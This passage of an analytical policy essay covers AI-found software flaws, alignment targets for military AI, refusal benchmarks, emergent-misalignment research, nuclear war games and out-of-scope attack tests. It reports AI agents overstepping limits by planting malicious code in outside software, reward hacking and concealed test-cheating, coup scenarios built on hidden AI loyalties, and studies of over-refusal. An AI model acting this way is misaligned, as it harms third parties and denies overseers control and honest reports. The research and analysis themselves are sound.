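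Rediscovery also does not always cause harm. If the second finder is a company's own security team, it repairs the flaw and the agency merely loses a source. Theft is more dangerous because a thief is nearly always hostile. At RAND's rediscovery rate, an agency has a 16 percent chance of losing control of a flaw within three years. If it also ran a 5 percent yearly risk of theft, that chance would rise to about 28 percent. A thief may also take the whole collection at once, and the Shadow Brokers seem to have taken a good part of the NSA's tools.

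### AI systems that find flaws in bulk

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that could find zero-days and write exploits for them. It gave selected defenders early access through Project Glasswing but did not release the model to the public. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). About 50 organizations joined at the start, and OpenAI and Google were preparing similar programs (Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*).

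The VEP had never handled numbers like these. By late May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and counted 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of them apparently of high or critical severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed over 90 percent. Glasswing as a whole found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*.

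The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that the company Rival Security found one of Mythos's celebrated discoveries was already in the model's training data. It also reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, ran the model on curl's 178,000 lines of code and thought the results were no more advanced than those of existing tools. Both criticisms are more about how difficult the flaws were to find than how many the model found. A flaw that existing tools could have found already has a high *r*, which is a reason to report it.

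There is some direct evidence that rediscovery of software flaws is getting faster. In May, according to Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching*, Google reported the first known case of hackers using AI to find and exploit a zero-day. In August, researchers using an OpenAI model found serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, and reported them privately. The repair took about two months. Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow* reports that Amazon saw someone trying to exploit the flaws four days before the public announcement. The attacker may have found them independently or learned of them from a leak, but either way they stayed secret for weeks rather than years. Che's *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder* describes the flaws that governments used to hoard as going from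 scarce to abundant.

The volume of flaws also strains a review board. Jason Healey, a cyber policy scholar, estimated in 2016 that the government was adding only a handful of zero-days a year to its stock. If an agency's AI found 1,000 and board members spent half an hour on each, the review would take 500 hours, or more than twelve full working weeks. Withholding 9 percent, the share implied by the NSA's old figure, would then add 90 flaws to the stock in one round. In *After the Flood* (2026), Healey and Michael Daniel, who was Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argue that the flood of flaws demands changes to the American process for retaining them. When the article appeared in September, the government had announced no revision of the 2017 charter.

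### Government access to the new models

President Trump's June order on frontier models gives the NSA several roles. The NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber abilities, according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials can also help developers choose the trusted partners who get a covered model after the government's 30 days of voluntary early access. The terms of that access may limit how the government uses a model, but during that month the agencies could find flaws that companies can't yet find because they don't have the model.

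Officials may use the early access for attack as well as defense. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expects agencies to probe the models for both purposes. It also says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to one frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. The government can therefore use the best tools for finding flaws and influence who else has them. Much of the detail is secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) complained in October that the administration had still not published its framework for frontier models, and that it was unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

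The public record of what intelligence agencies do with these models is thin and mostly covers defensive work. In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* that testing of Mythos had found flaws in secret government systems. When the PHP repair came out in October, the NSA warned organizations to take their websites offline if they could not install it at once. There is no comparable public evidence of the NSA using an AI model to find flaws for its own operations, but this absence is weak evidence either way, since an agency would hide such work.

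Trump's order also created a clearinghouse to find, check and repair software flaws, which the White House announced on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury, the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Department of War manage it, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, and it passes flaws to software makers through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Its stated purpose is defensive, and the Treasury is not a spy agency. But Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* pointed out in July that the announcement did not explain how the program would choose software to test, how long findings would stay private, or whether it would share all of them in the same way. Without those details, it is unclear whether a flaw reported for repair could first go to people who would rather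 keep it secret.

In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Department of War asks staff to approach "risk tradeoffs, 'equities', and other subjective questions as if we were at war". This may not refer to the VEP. The sentence appears under a heading about obstacles to sharing data, testing software and signing contracts, the strategy never mentions the VEP, and in Pentagon usage "equities" can mean any office's interest in a decision. But Hegseth addressed the memorandum to the heads of the combatant commands and defense agencies, which include Cyber Command and the NSA, and his department has a seat on the VEP's review board. An official who applied the sentence to software flaws would probably keep more of them secret.

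### The case for withholding some flaws

Intelligence agencies have a serious reply to critics of withholding software flaws. Spying on a hostile government's weapons program or a terrorist group's phones often requires a way into the device, and the targets use the same commercial products as everyone else. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the 2017 charter, had earlier led the NSA's hacking unit. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes his argument that withheld flaws can work against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". An agency can also use what it learns inside a foreign hacker's network to warn the hacker's victims.

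If one country discloses the flaws it finds, others can still exploit flaws they keep secret. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and Western analysts suspect that its intelligence agencies see the reports. An exploit can be used against chosen targets, while a weakened standard puts every user at risk, including people no one has an interest in. Someone can therefore accept a small stock of withheld flaws and still condemn a weakened standard such as Dual_EC_DRBG.

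Reporting a flaw also does less good than critics sometimes assume, because somebody still has to repair it. Shivam's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000+ vulnerabilities, flags security bottleneck* reports that maintainers had repaired 97 of the more than 23,000 flaws Anthropic had counted in open-source software by May. Most were still waiting for someone to check or report them, so the proportion should rise. Operators also take time to install a repair after it is published. Che cites figures showing that American operators had repaired only about a quarter of their exposed services a week after the PHP announcement.

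The reply justifies a small, closely reviewed stock. It is less convincing for a large one, because the flaws in it would be easy to find, so a rival could probably find them too. Melissa Hathaway, who worked on cyber policy for Presidents Bush and Obama, argues from the same evidence for a coordinated effort to repair flaws before adversaries use them. Her abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), describes a growing tension between offensive and defensive interests and a rapidly narrowing window.

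### Flaw-finding by a project that is ahead

A state AGI project might avoid the problem of easy discovery for a while. If its model were much better than any other, it could find flaws that nobody else could, so "nobody but us" would be true and *r* would be close to zero. Officials would then have their best argument for secrecy.

The argument would stop holding once a rival caught up. Suppose that *r*, the yearly chance that somebody else finds a given flaw, is 2 percent for the two years in which the project leads, then jumps to 60 percent in the third because another country has a similar model. The chance that somebody else finds the flaw within the three years is 1 − 0.98² × 0.4, or about 62 percent, and nearly all of that risk falls in the last year. The jump would also affect every flaw in the stock at once. A theft of the project's model weights could have the same effect without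 warning.

Software makers could not repair years' worth of withheld flaws in the few weeks after a rival caught up. An agency that planned to disclose the flaws eventually would have to start while it was still ahead, when they were most useful to its own hackers.

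## Obedience, lawfulness and refusal as alignment targets

An agency that keeps a software flaw secret still needs someone to write the attack that exploits it, and it can increasingly give that job to an AI model. Whether the model complies depends partly on its alignment target. A defense-led AGI program could choose among different targets, but premise 4 of the critics' argument is that it would choose obedience to command. However, military law does not require even soldiers to obey every order.

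### Four targets

A model trained for command obedience carries out any order from an authorized superior. It might check that the order is genuine and that the officer has the authority to give it, but it leaves people to judge whether the order is legal.

Under lawful obedience, the model does what its superiors want unless the order would break the law, in which case it refuses. It therefore has to make at least a first judgment about what the law requires.

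With value-based refusal, developers train the model to weigh an order against moral principles and to decline it if it seems seriously wrong, even if it is legal. Whoever trains the model chooses the principles, so a company and a defense ministry could train copies of the same model to refuse different things.

Nate Soares and colleagues brought the term "corrigibility" into AI safety in 2015 to describe a model's acceptance of correction. A corrigible model lets the people responsible for it stop it, change its instructions, retrain it or shut it down, and it does not deceive them or sabotage their work. It may decline a task, but it does so openly and lets them give the task to someone else.

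### The same three orders

The targets differ most clearly when they are applied to the same orders. Suppose a general at war asks for a plan to bomb an ammunition depot with no civilians nearby, which would be a lawful attack.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI models on military doctrine, includes a sample question that can be adapted into an order of doubtful legality. In this example, an attack would probably kill 15 civilians, and intelligence officers rate the military advantage as significant. The law of war allows the attack only if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive in relation to the expected advantage and the attacker takes feasible precautions.

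*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), describes an imagined case of a plainly unlawful order. In 2032, a president who is losing her reelection campaign secretly orders a team of military cyber agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

| Target | Depot with no civilians nearby | Strike likely to kill 15 civilians | Killing the president's opponent |
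|---|---|---|---|
| Command obedience | Plans the attack | Plans the attack, perhaps after reporting the expected deaths | Carries out the order if it is genuine |
| Lawful obedience | Plans the attack | Asks for missing facts, proposes precautions, and refuses if the harm looks excessive | Refuses |
| Value-based refusal | Plans or refuses, depending on its values | May refuse even if a military lawyer approves | Refuses, if its values are sound |
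| Corrigibility | May help or openly decline | May help or openly decline, and stops if told to | May decline, but does not resist retraining |

The depot case is a problem only for value-based refusal, because a model trained never to help kill anyone would be useless to an air force. Command obedience fails in the campaign bus case. The doubtful strike is hardest for lawful obedience, because the law sets no specific limit on how many deaths are excessive.

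Developers can combine corrigibility with the other targets because it does not settle whether the model should carry out any of the three orders. A corrigible model trained for lawful obedience would refuse to hack the bus, but it would let the president's staff retrain a copy until the copy complied. Corrigibility therefore protects people from a model with bad judgment but not from whoever controls the retraining.

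### What the Pentagon asked for in January 2026

The best official evidence of what an American defense sponsor would want is the AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. It commits the Department of War to models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth told the under secretary for acquisition to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The department later had a dispute with Anthropic over such terms.

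Hegseth kept the word "lawful", so he did not ask for models that obey illegal orders. He was also writing about usage policies, not training, so a model could still refuse a request that the contract permits.

Another demand in the memorandum does affect training. Hegseth barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and gave the Pentagon's AI office 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a main criterion for purchases. He named diversity programs and "social ideology" as his targets, not refusals to help with violence. A vendor seeking a contract might still decide that a model with fewer refusals would be less risky to offer.

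In a paragraph on speed, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment or say how much imperfection he would accept. The claim is hard to defend as a general rule because the harm a misaligned model can do depends on its job. A flawed model that drafts memos wastes time, but one of the strategy's seven main projects is to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth also wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test whether a model can tell a lawful order from an unlawful one.

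Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the strategy never mentions the ethical use of AI. It interprets "any lawful use" to mean that AI has to meet only the legal standard the department applies to force in general, not a higher standard of "meaningful human control". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has long used a looser phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Hegseth did not rescind any preference for human control, so commanders could reach different conclusions about how much they need.

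The memorandum is good evidence that a defense-led program would want fewer refusals. It is weaker evidence that the program would want command obedience, because "any lawful use" is compatible with both a model that checks legality itself and one that leaves the question to the department's lawyers.

### Two tests of refusal

Military users have a fair complaint about refusals. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) describe tests by their company, EdgeRunner AI, which develops models for military use. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without help from AI, choosing ones that soldiers commonly ask and that current models would probably refuse to answer.

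EdgeRunner put the questions to 31 public models. GPT-5 Nano answered 1.5 percent and DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7 percent, the highest rate. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1 percent with step-by-step reasoning off and 16.6 percent with it on.

To score the responses, software searched for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, another AI model classified the response as a refusal, a deflection or an admission of ignorance. A model that dodged a question without using any of the phrases would probably have counted as answering it. The test did not measure whether the answers were correct. FitzGerald and colleagues argue that military models should never refuse, and they sharply reduced refusals in a model of their own.

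Johns and colleagues found almost no refusals when they tested 21 AI models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. They used AI models to write the questions from passages of the source texts, and people then checked them. They counted any reply that did not choose one of the three options as a refusal. Six models accounted for all 33 refusals, about 0.3 percent of replies.

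| | FitzGerald and colleagues | Johns and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 221 open questions | 519 multiple-choice questions |
| Selection | Chosen as likely to cause refusals | Drawn from doctrine and checked by hand to avoid violence |
| Highest refusal rate | 98.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini's refusal rate | 94.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1's refusal rate | 25.8% | 1.3% |

GPT-5 Mini took both tests, so the difference must come mainly from the questions. EdgeRunner's veterans looked for questions that models refuse, while Johns and colleagues removed violent content so that particular words would not trigger safety filters. Choosing between three statements of a rule is also easier than giving a soldier practical advice. DeepSeek R1 was the most willing of the public models in EdgeRunner's test but had the second-highest refusal rate in ARMOR 2025, so a refusal rate depends on both the model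 and the questions.

Neither study shows how often models would refuse soldiers' questions in ordinary work. GPT-5 Mini would refuse about 5 percent of a unit's questions if one in twenty resembled EdgeRunner's and the rest resembled those in ARMOR 2025, and about 47 percent if half resembled EdgeRunner's. The newest models in either study date from late 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

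The studies also tested models with questions rather than orders. A model that answered every question from EdgeRunner's veterans might still refuse an order to kill a presidential candidate. Nor does a high refusal rate show that a model understands the law. Johns and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused some questions about when troops may fire, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered their safety training. Removing such refusals would not necessarily make a model less lawful.

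A program that treats every refusal as a fault and drives the number of refusals to zero could also remove the ones it should want, unless it tests for those separately with unlawful orders. Johns and colleagues, whose work the Office of Naval Research partly funded, recommend refusals that distinguish lawful requests from prohibited ones. They also suggest a separate checking system that passes uncertain cases to a person. Their recommendation is close to lawful obedience, so military funding does not always lead researchers to ask for obedience alone.

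Good scores on ARMOR 2025 are weak evidence of how a model would handle doubtful orders. The best models chose the right answer about 95 percent of the time, but the question about 15 civilian deaths only requires picking the rule that applies, which a model can do without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Johns and colleagues found that the models were better at recognizing facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing values.

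### The case for obedience

Under civilian control of the armed forces, elected leaders decide when to use force. If a president ordered a lawful strike and the Air Force's planning model refused on moral grounds, its unelected engineers would in effect have vetoed the order. Someone who approved of that veto might still object if developers trained a model to favor more force than the government does.

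Obedience also makes it easier to hold someone responsible. Military law can punish a commander for an unlawful order, but only if the order caused what happened. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that command responsibility collapses when an AI agent accepts a correction and then carries on much as before.

Commanders also need to know in advance what a model will do. If a planning system refused halfway through an operation, the troops relying on it could die, and an enemy who learned what triggered its refusals might try to cause them. The model could also misjudge an order, since a strike that looks excessive from the files it has may be lawful in light of intelligence that the general has seen and the model has not.

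These arguments are strong against value-based refusal in a military system but weaker against lawful obedience. American officers swear to support the Constitution, so civilian control includes limits on what civilians may order. Accountability also fails if nobody can punish the person who gave the order. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional powers. O'Keefe and colleagues note that dissenting justices feared this immunity would cover an order like the one in their story, though other lawyers dispute that reading.

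### The duty to refuse

American soldiers must obey lawful orders, and courts-martial generally presume that an order is lawful. The presumption does not cover an order to commit an obvious crime. A soldier who carries one out cannot use the order as a defense if a person of ordinary sense would have known it was illegal. In 1971, a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. He argued that he had followed orders, and the military courts rejected the argument. O'Keefe and colleagues write that a soldier would have a duty to disobey an order to kill the president's opponent.

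A soldier's duty is close to lawful obedience, with a strong presumption that a superior's orders are lawful. A program that trained its models for command obedience would hold them to a lower standard than the military holds a private.

Human refusal also makes illegal plans harder to carry out. If a plan needs 50 people and each independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them comply is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. Fifty copies of one model would probably all respond alike, so the chance would stay near 95 percent. Real soldiers influence one another, and many obeyed at My Lai, so human refusal is a weaker check than this calculation suggests, but a leader who depends on many people still has to worry that any of them might refuse.

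### AI loyal to a few leaders

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that even dictators have depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse, and that advanced AI could replace them with systems loyal to one person or a small group. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so a leader would not need to automate a whole army.

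One of their scenarios shows how this could happen without anyone openly choosing command obedience. During a crisis with a rival power, military officials buy robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander in chief. Developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but do not specify which takes priority, and in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders.

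In a second scenario, the director of a national superintelligence project in the United States replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. These systems build a hidden loyalty to him into later models, which the armed forces adopt after security tests fail to detect it. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director sends robots to surround the White House. The president's officers cannot stop them, because the robots had only appeared to obey the chain of command.

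Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that both scenarios require AI far more capable than today's, and armed forces that have handed much of their fighting to machines. They also concede that leaders have legitimate authority, that an AI system may lack the context to judge an order, and that people may be reluctant to let it do so. Current military systems follow instructions, and their operators judge whether those instructions are legal. This is safer while there are still many operators.

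They want military AI to follow the law, but they do not rely on the model's judgment alone. They would also divide command so that no one person can direct enough of the AI to stage a coup. Orders might need approval from several senior officials, and perhaps a judge could veto them. They also want the armed forces to build their systems with AI from several independent projects, which might not be possible if there is only a single national project.

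### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues propose law-following AI as a middle position between blind obedience and refusal based on the model's own values. A law-following AI is loyal to the person or organization it works for, but refuses to break the law on their behalf or to use illegal means to carry out a lawful order. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which treats the law only as a source of risk to its employer. A henchman smuggling drugs would obey speed limits, but only to avoid being stopped by the police.

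O'Keefe and colleagues see government as the most urgent case because courts often struggle to correct officials' abuses afterward. In one of their examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under federal civil rights law. If an AI system running the prison did the same thing, there would be no person to sue, and in a state with strong legal immunity the prisoner might have no remedy. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore bar AI agents from certain government jobs unless their developers could show that they rigorously follow the law.

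In a follow-up report, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, give several reasons to prefer law to moral values as a limit on AI models. Elected legislatures make laws, while developers choose a model's values. Laws are also written down in recognized places and tend to be more precise than moral principles, and courts can settle disagreements about them. These reasons largely answer the complaint about unelected engineers. However, a law-following model would carry out a cruel order if the law allowed it.

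Language models can read statutes directly, so programmers don't have to translate each law into computer code, as lawyers once assumed they would. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 was earning A+ grades on some law school exams. These abilities make it more practical to train AI to follow the law, but exam grades are a limited guide to how a model would handle a wartime order that no court has considered.

### When the law is unsettled or can change

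O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a law-following model relying on its own reading of the law might reach a radical conclusion and act on it. They find it more appealing to have the model predict what a court would decide. The prediction would have to ignore improper influences, such as the chance of bribing a judge or obtaining a pardon.

Predicting how courts would rule works worst in the areas where a defense-led program would operate. Many legal rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a judge. Courts seldom review a military commander's estimate of civilian harm, so a model that had to judge the strike on 15 civilians would have few decisions to learn from.

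Laws written for people also fit AI systems imperfectly. Many crimes depend on what the offender intended, and lawyers disagree about whether an AI system can intend anything. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI systems do them at superhuman speed or scale. A model could therefore obey every existing law and still cause harm that legislators had no reason to forbid.

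Strict compliance also has drawbacks. Participants at the workshop observed that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Developers would have to decide whether a model should follow a law's literal text or its purpose, and millions of copies would then apply that choice. If one district judge's ruling could change how every law-following system behaved, anyone with a stake in the outcome would pressure that judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such disputes to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country.

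The hardest problem for a defense-led program is that the president can interpret the law for the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. In August 2002 that office advised the CIA that waterboarding and other harsh interrogation methods would not violate the law against torture. It withdrew the broader of its two opinions in 2004. A model trained to accept the office's opinions would have treated waterboarding as lawful in 2003, while one trained to predict court rulings might have refused to help with it. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require agents that reject a president's interpretation, or whether that would intrude on the president's authority.

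Premise 4 is therefore most likely to be right about disputed orders. A defense-led program could train its models to refuse an order to murder a political candidate, as military law already requires of soldiers, and still leave every contested legal question to the president's lawyers. On those contested questions, a model trained for lawful obedience would act much like one trained to obey command.

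## Whether training for weapons work changes a model's general behavior

Premise 5 of the critics' argument is that models trained to obey command would be more dangerous than models that can refuse some orders. They might carry out unlawful orders. Training for weapons work could also make a model less honest or less careful at everything else, which would affect civilians who used the same model too.

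### Insecure code and the classroom control

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several AI models, meaning they trained the finished models further on a narrow set of examples, in which an assistant answered programming requests with code that had security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began giving toxic and harmful answers to general questions, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model specialized for programming.

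Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as teaching material. The effect therefore depended on the reason given for writing the flawed code as well as on the flaws.

Later researchers have tightened the definition of emergent misalignment. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) counts an answer only if it is misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the fine-tuning. If a model trained on risky financial advice gives a reckless answer about making money quickly, the answer doesn't count because it is on the subject of the training. The coherence test excludes nonsense from a model that the training has damaged.

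### How reliably the effect appears

Researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other material, but they disagree about how common it is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent effects in only 2 of 12 open models. The effects were concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters, and severity rose with size (a correlation of 0.67). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds no clear relationship with size across eight open models and thirteen sets of training data. Deception increased more consistently than other bad behavior, and some models with low overall scores still changed substantially in particular ways.

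The disagreement matters because an AGI model would probably be larger than any of these. But a correlation across 12 models is weak evidence about whether size matters, since only two of them showed the effect consistently and the affected models may also share something in their earlier training.

Small details of the data can change the result. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers first found that a few good examples realigned a misaligned model almost immediately. Most of that effect came from a difference in answer length. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

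Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer a way to predict where the bad behavior will spread. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded each model's internal activity on the training examples and on 822 test questions that a model could answer harmfully. They measured how far each question lay from the center of the training examples. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the center tended to draw more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

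The form of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as computer code, and code as advice, while keeping the content the same, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5 percent on average. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because an AI judge scored the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of about 0.6).

Developers can also prevent much of the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models usually master the new task before they become misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept more than 90 percent of task performance. Where researchers could not stop early, adjusting the model less at each training step removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of task performance. A military program could use both methods, but its director would have to accept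 slightly lower scores on the military task for a benefit that military tests would not measure.

### What the control implies for military training

A defense program would normally present its work as legitimate. Its training examples might include an order, the authority behind it and a legal basis for the target. The classroom control gives some reason to expect that such training would cause less misbehavior outside the training task than the insecure code did.

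The two kinds of training also differ in who gets hurt. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a simple way to check web addresses. The assistant recommends a loose rule and dismisses a stricter one as unnecessary, so it harms the person it is supposed to help. A model that helps an officer plan a lawful attack serves its user and harms someone else. The insecure-code experiment doesn't show whether training on that kind of harm would change a model's general behavior.

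The control offers only limited reassurance, though, because a model might generalize differently from a lawful air raid, which kills people, than from a security class, which harms nobody. The model might also learn to accept any official-sounding reason, which would make it easier for an impostor or a corrupt superior to misuse. The experiments don't establish either possibility, and no published test settles either one.

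The findings on distance suggest that a military trainer should check conversational advice to commanders before attack code, because the advice more closely resembles ordinary chat. If some of that advice were bad, training on it might be more likely to harm the model's answers to the public than training on bad code would. This is a guess from experiments on small sets of deliberately harmful data, and competent military advice may not be harmful in the relevant sense.

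Training by reward could harm a model's general behavior even without any violent content. Li and colleagues cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a fault in the scoring instead of doing the task. Military planners rely heavily on simulators, and a model trained in one could learn to win by exploiting its mistakes. Civilian programs have the same problem. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked for cheating in its own tests had attempted it. AISI reports that the models did not reliably admit this when asked.

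### Language models in nuclear war games

Researchers now have language models play rival leaders in war games, which simulate conflicts. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) reviews both studies and objects that such studies usually involve single decisions or simplified payoffs, which can't show how a long crisis develops.

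Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. Each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to full nuclear war. The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns, and each model also played once against itself.

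Each model played a leader 14 times, counting both sides of the games against itself. The table shows the share of those 14 in which the model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear threats or demonstrations | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
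| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers three cases of full war, and only Gemini's was deliberate. Payne included random accidents that replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and these turned two of GPT-5.2's lesser nuclear attacks and threats into full war. However, some of the paper's footnotes describe those two as the model's own choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

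GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used them in every game and won 75 percent of its games against the other models. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained under one time limit can be dangerous under another, so evaluators should vary the time limit.

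The rules explain some of this aggression. Payne told the models that one leader tolerated risk and was unpredictable, and some scenarios stated that the opportunity might not come again. A player who lost at the deadline had no later turn to recover, and no real lives were at stake. Scenarios with and without deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne can't fully isolate the deadline's effect. No humans played, so the games can't show whether people given the same instructions would have been more cautious.

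Fourteen appearances are also too few to estimate rare events. Claude never started a full nuclear war, but if the appearances were independent, that record would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19 percent.

Unlike a player in Payne's game, a fielded system would probably advise a staff, using real intelligence and under orders that ruled out most of the 30 options. The games therefore can't predict how often such a system would recommend a nuclear strike. They are more useful for finding weaknesses, such as GPT-5.2's reaction to deadlines, that a tester can then look for in the fielded system. The games also leave out peacetime choices, which *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) includes through scenarios on proliferation and arms control.

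The main limitation for premise 5 is that Payne tested general-purpose commercial models and had no version trained for military work to compare them with. His results are still a reason not to treat a civilian model as a safe baseline, since the models he tested used simulated nuclear weapons in about three-quarters of their appearances.

### Agents that attacked outside their limits

AISI tests how well AI models can break into computer networks by having them attack simulated networks it builds. In late July 2026, some of the models went beyond those networks. AISI found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by a real person unconnected to the test.

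AISI researchers then built a fully simulated test to see how often models would do this. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which a model has a hard hacking task, its earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to be on by accident. Other AI models played the part of the internet, so no real system was at risk. The researchers switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks.

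OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to plant malicious code in outside software in 29 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke the behavior, Astra did this in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions, the number fell to 4 of 49.

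In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a particular action in 82 percent of runs. It always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, and in 44 percent of runs it treated that reply as approval.

Astra often noted signs that its surroundings were fake, which may explain some of the attacks. Souly and colleagues still consider the behavior a failure to follow instructions, whether or not the target was real. OpenAI, however, reports that in its own tests Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true because AISI chose scenarios that resembled a known failure, while OpenAI summarized a wider set of tests.

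### Why the attacks don't show that weapons training was the cause

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, both good at cyberattack, as general-purpose language models. To show that attack training changed a model's general behavior, researchers would need to compare a model that had this training with an otherwise identical copy that didn't. AISI compared commercial models that differ in many ways.

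Skill is one of those differences. In a later AISI test on a well-defended simulated network, Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security. A weaker model may attempt fewer unauthorized attacks because it can't work out how to carry them out or runs out of time. Souly and colleagues note that some runs ended while the model was still stuck at an early stage. The rise from 6 to 29 percent could therefore reflect greater ability, greater willingness to break rules, or both.

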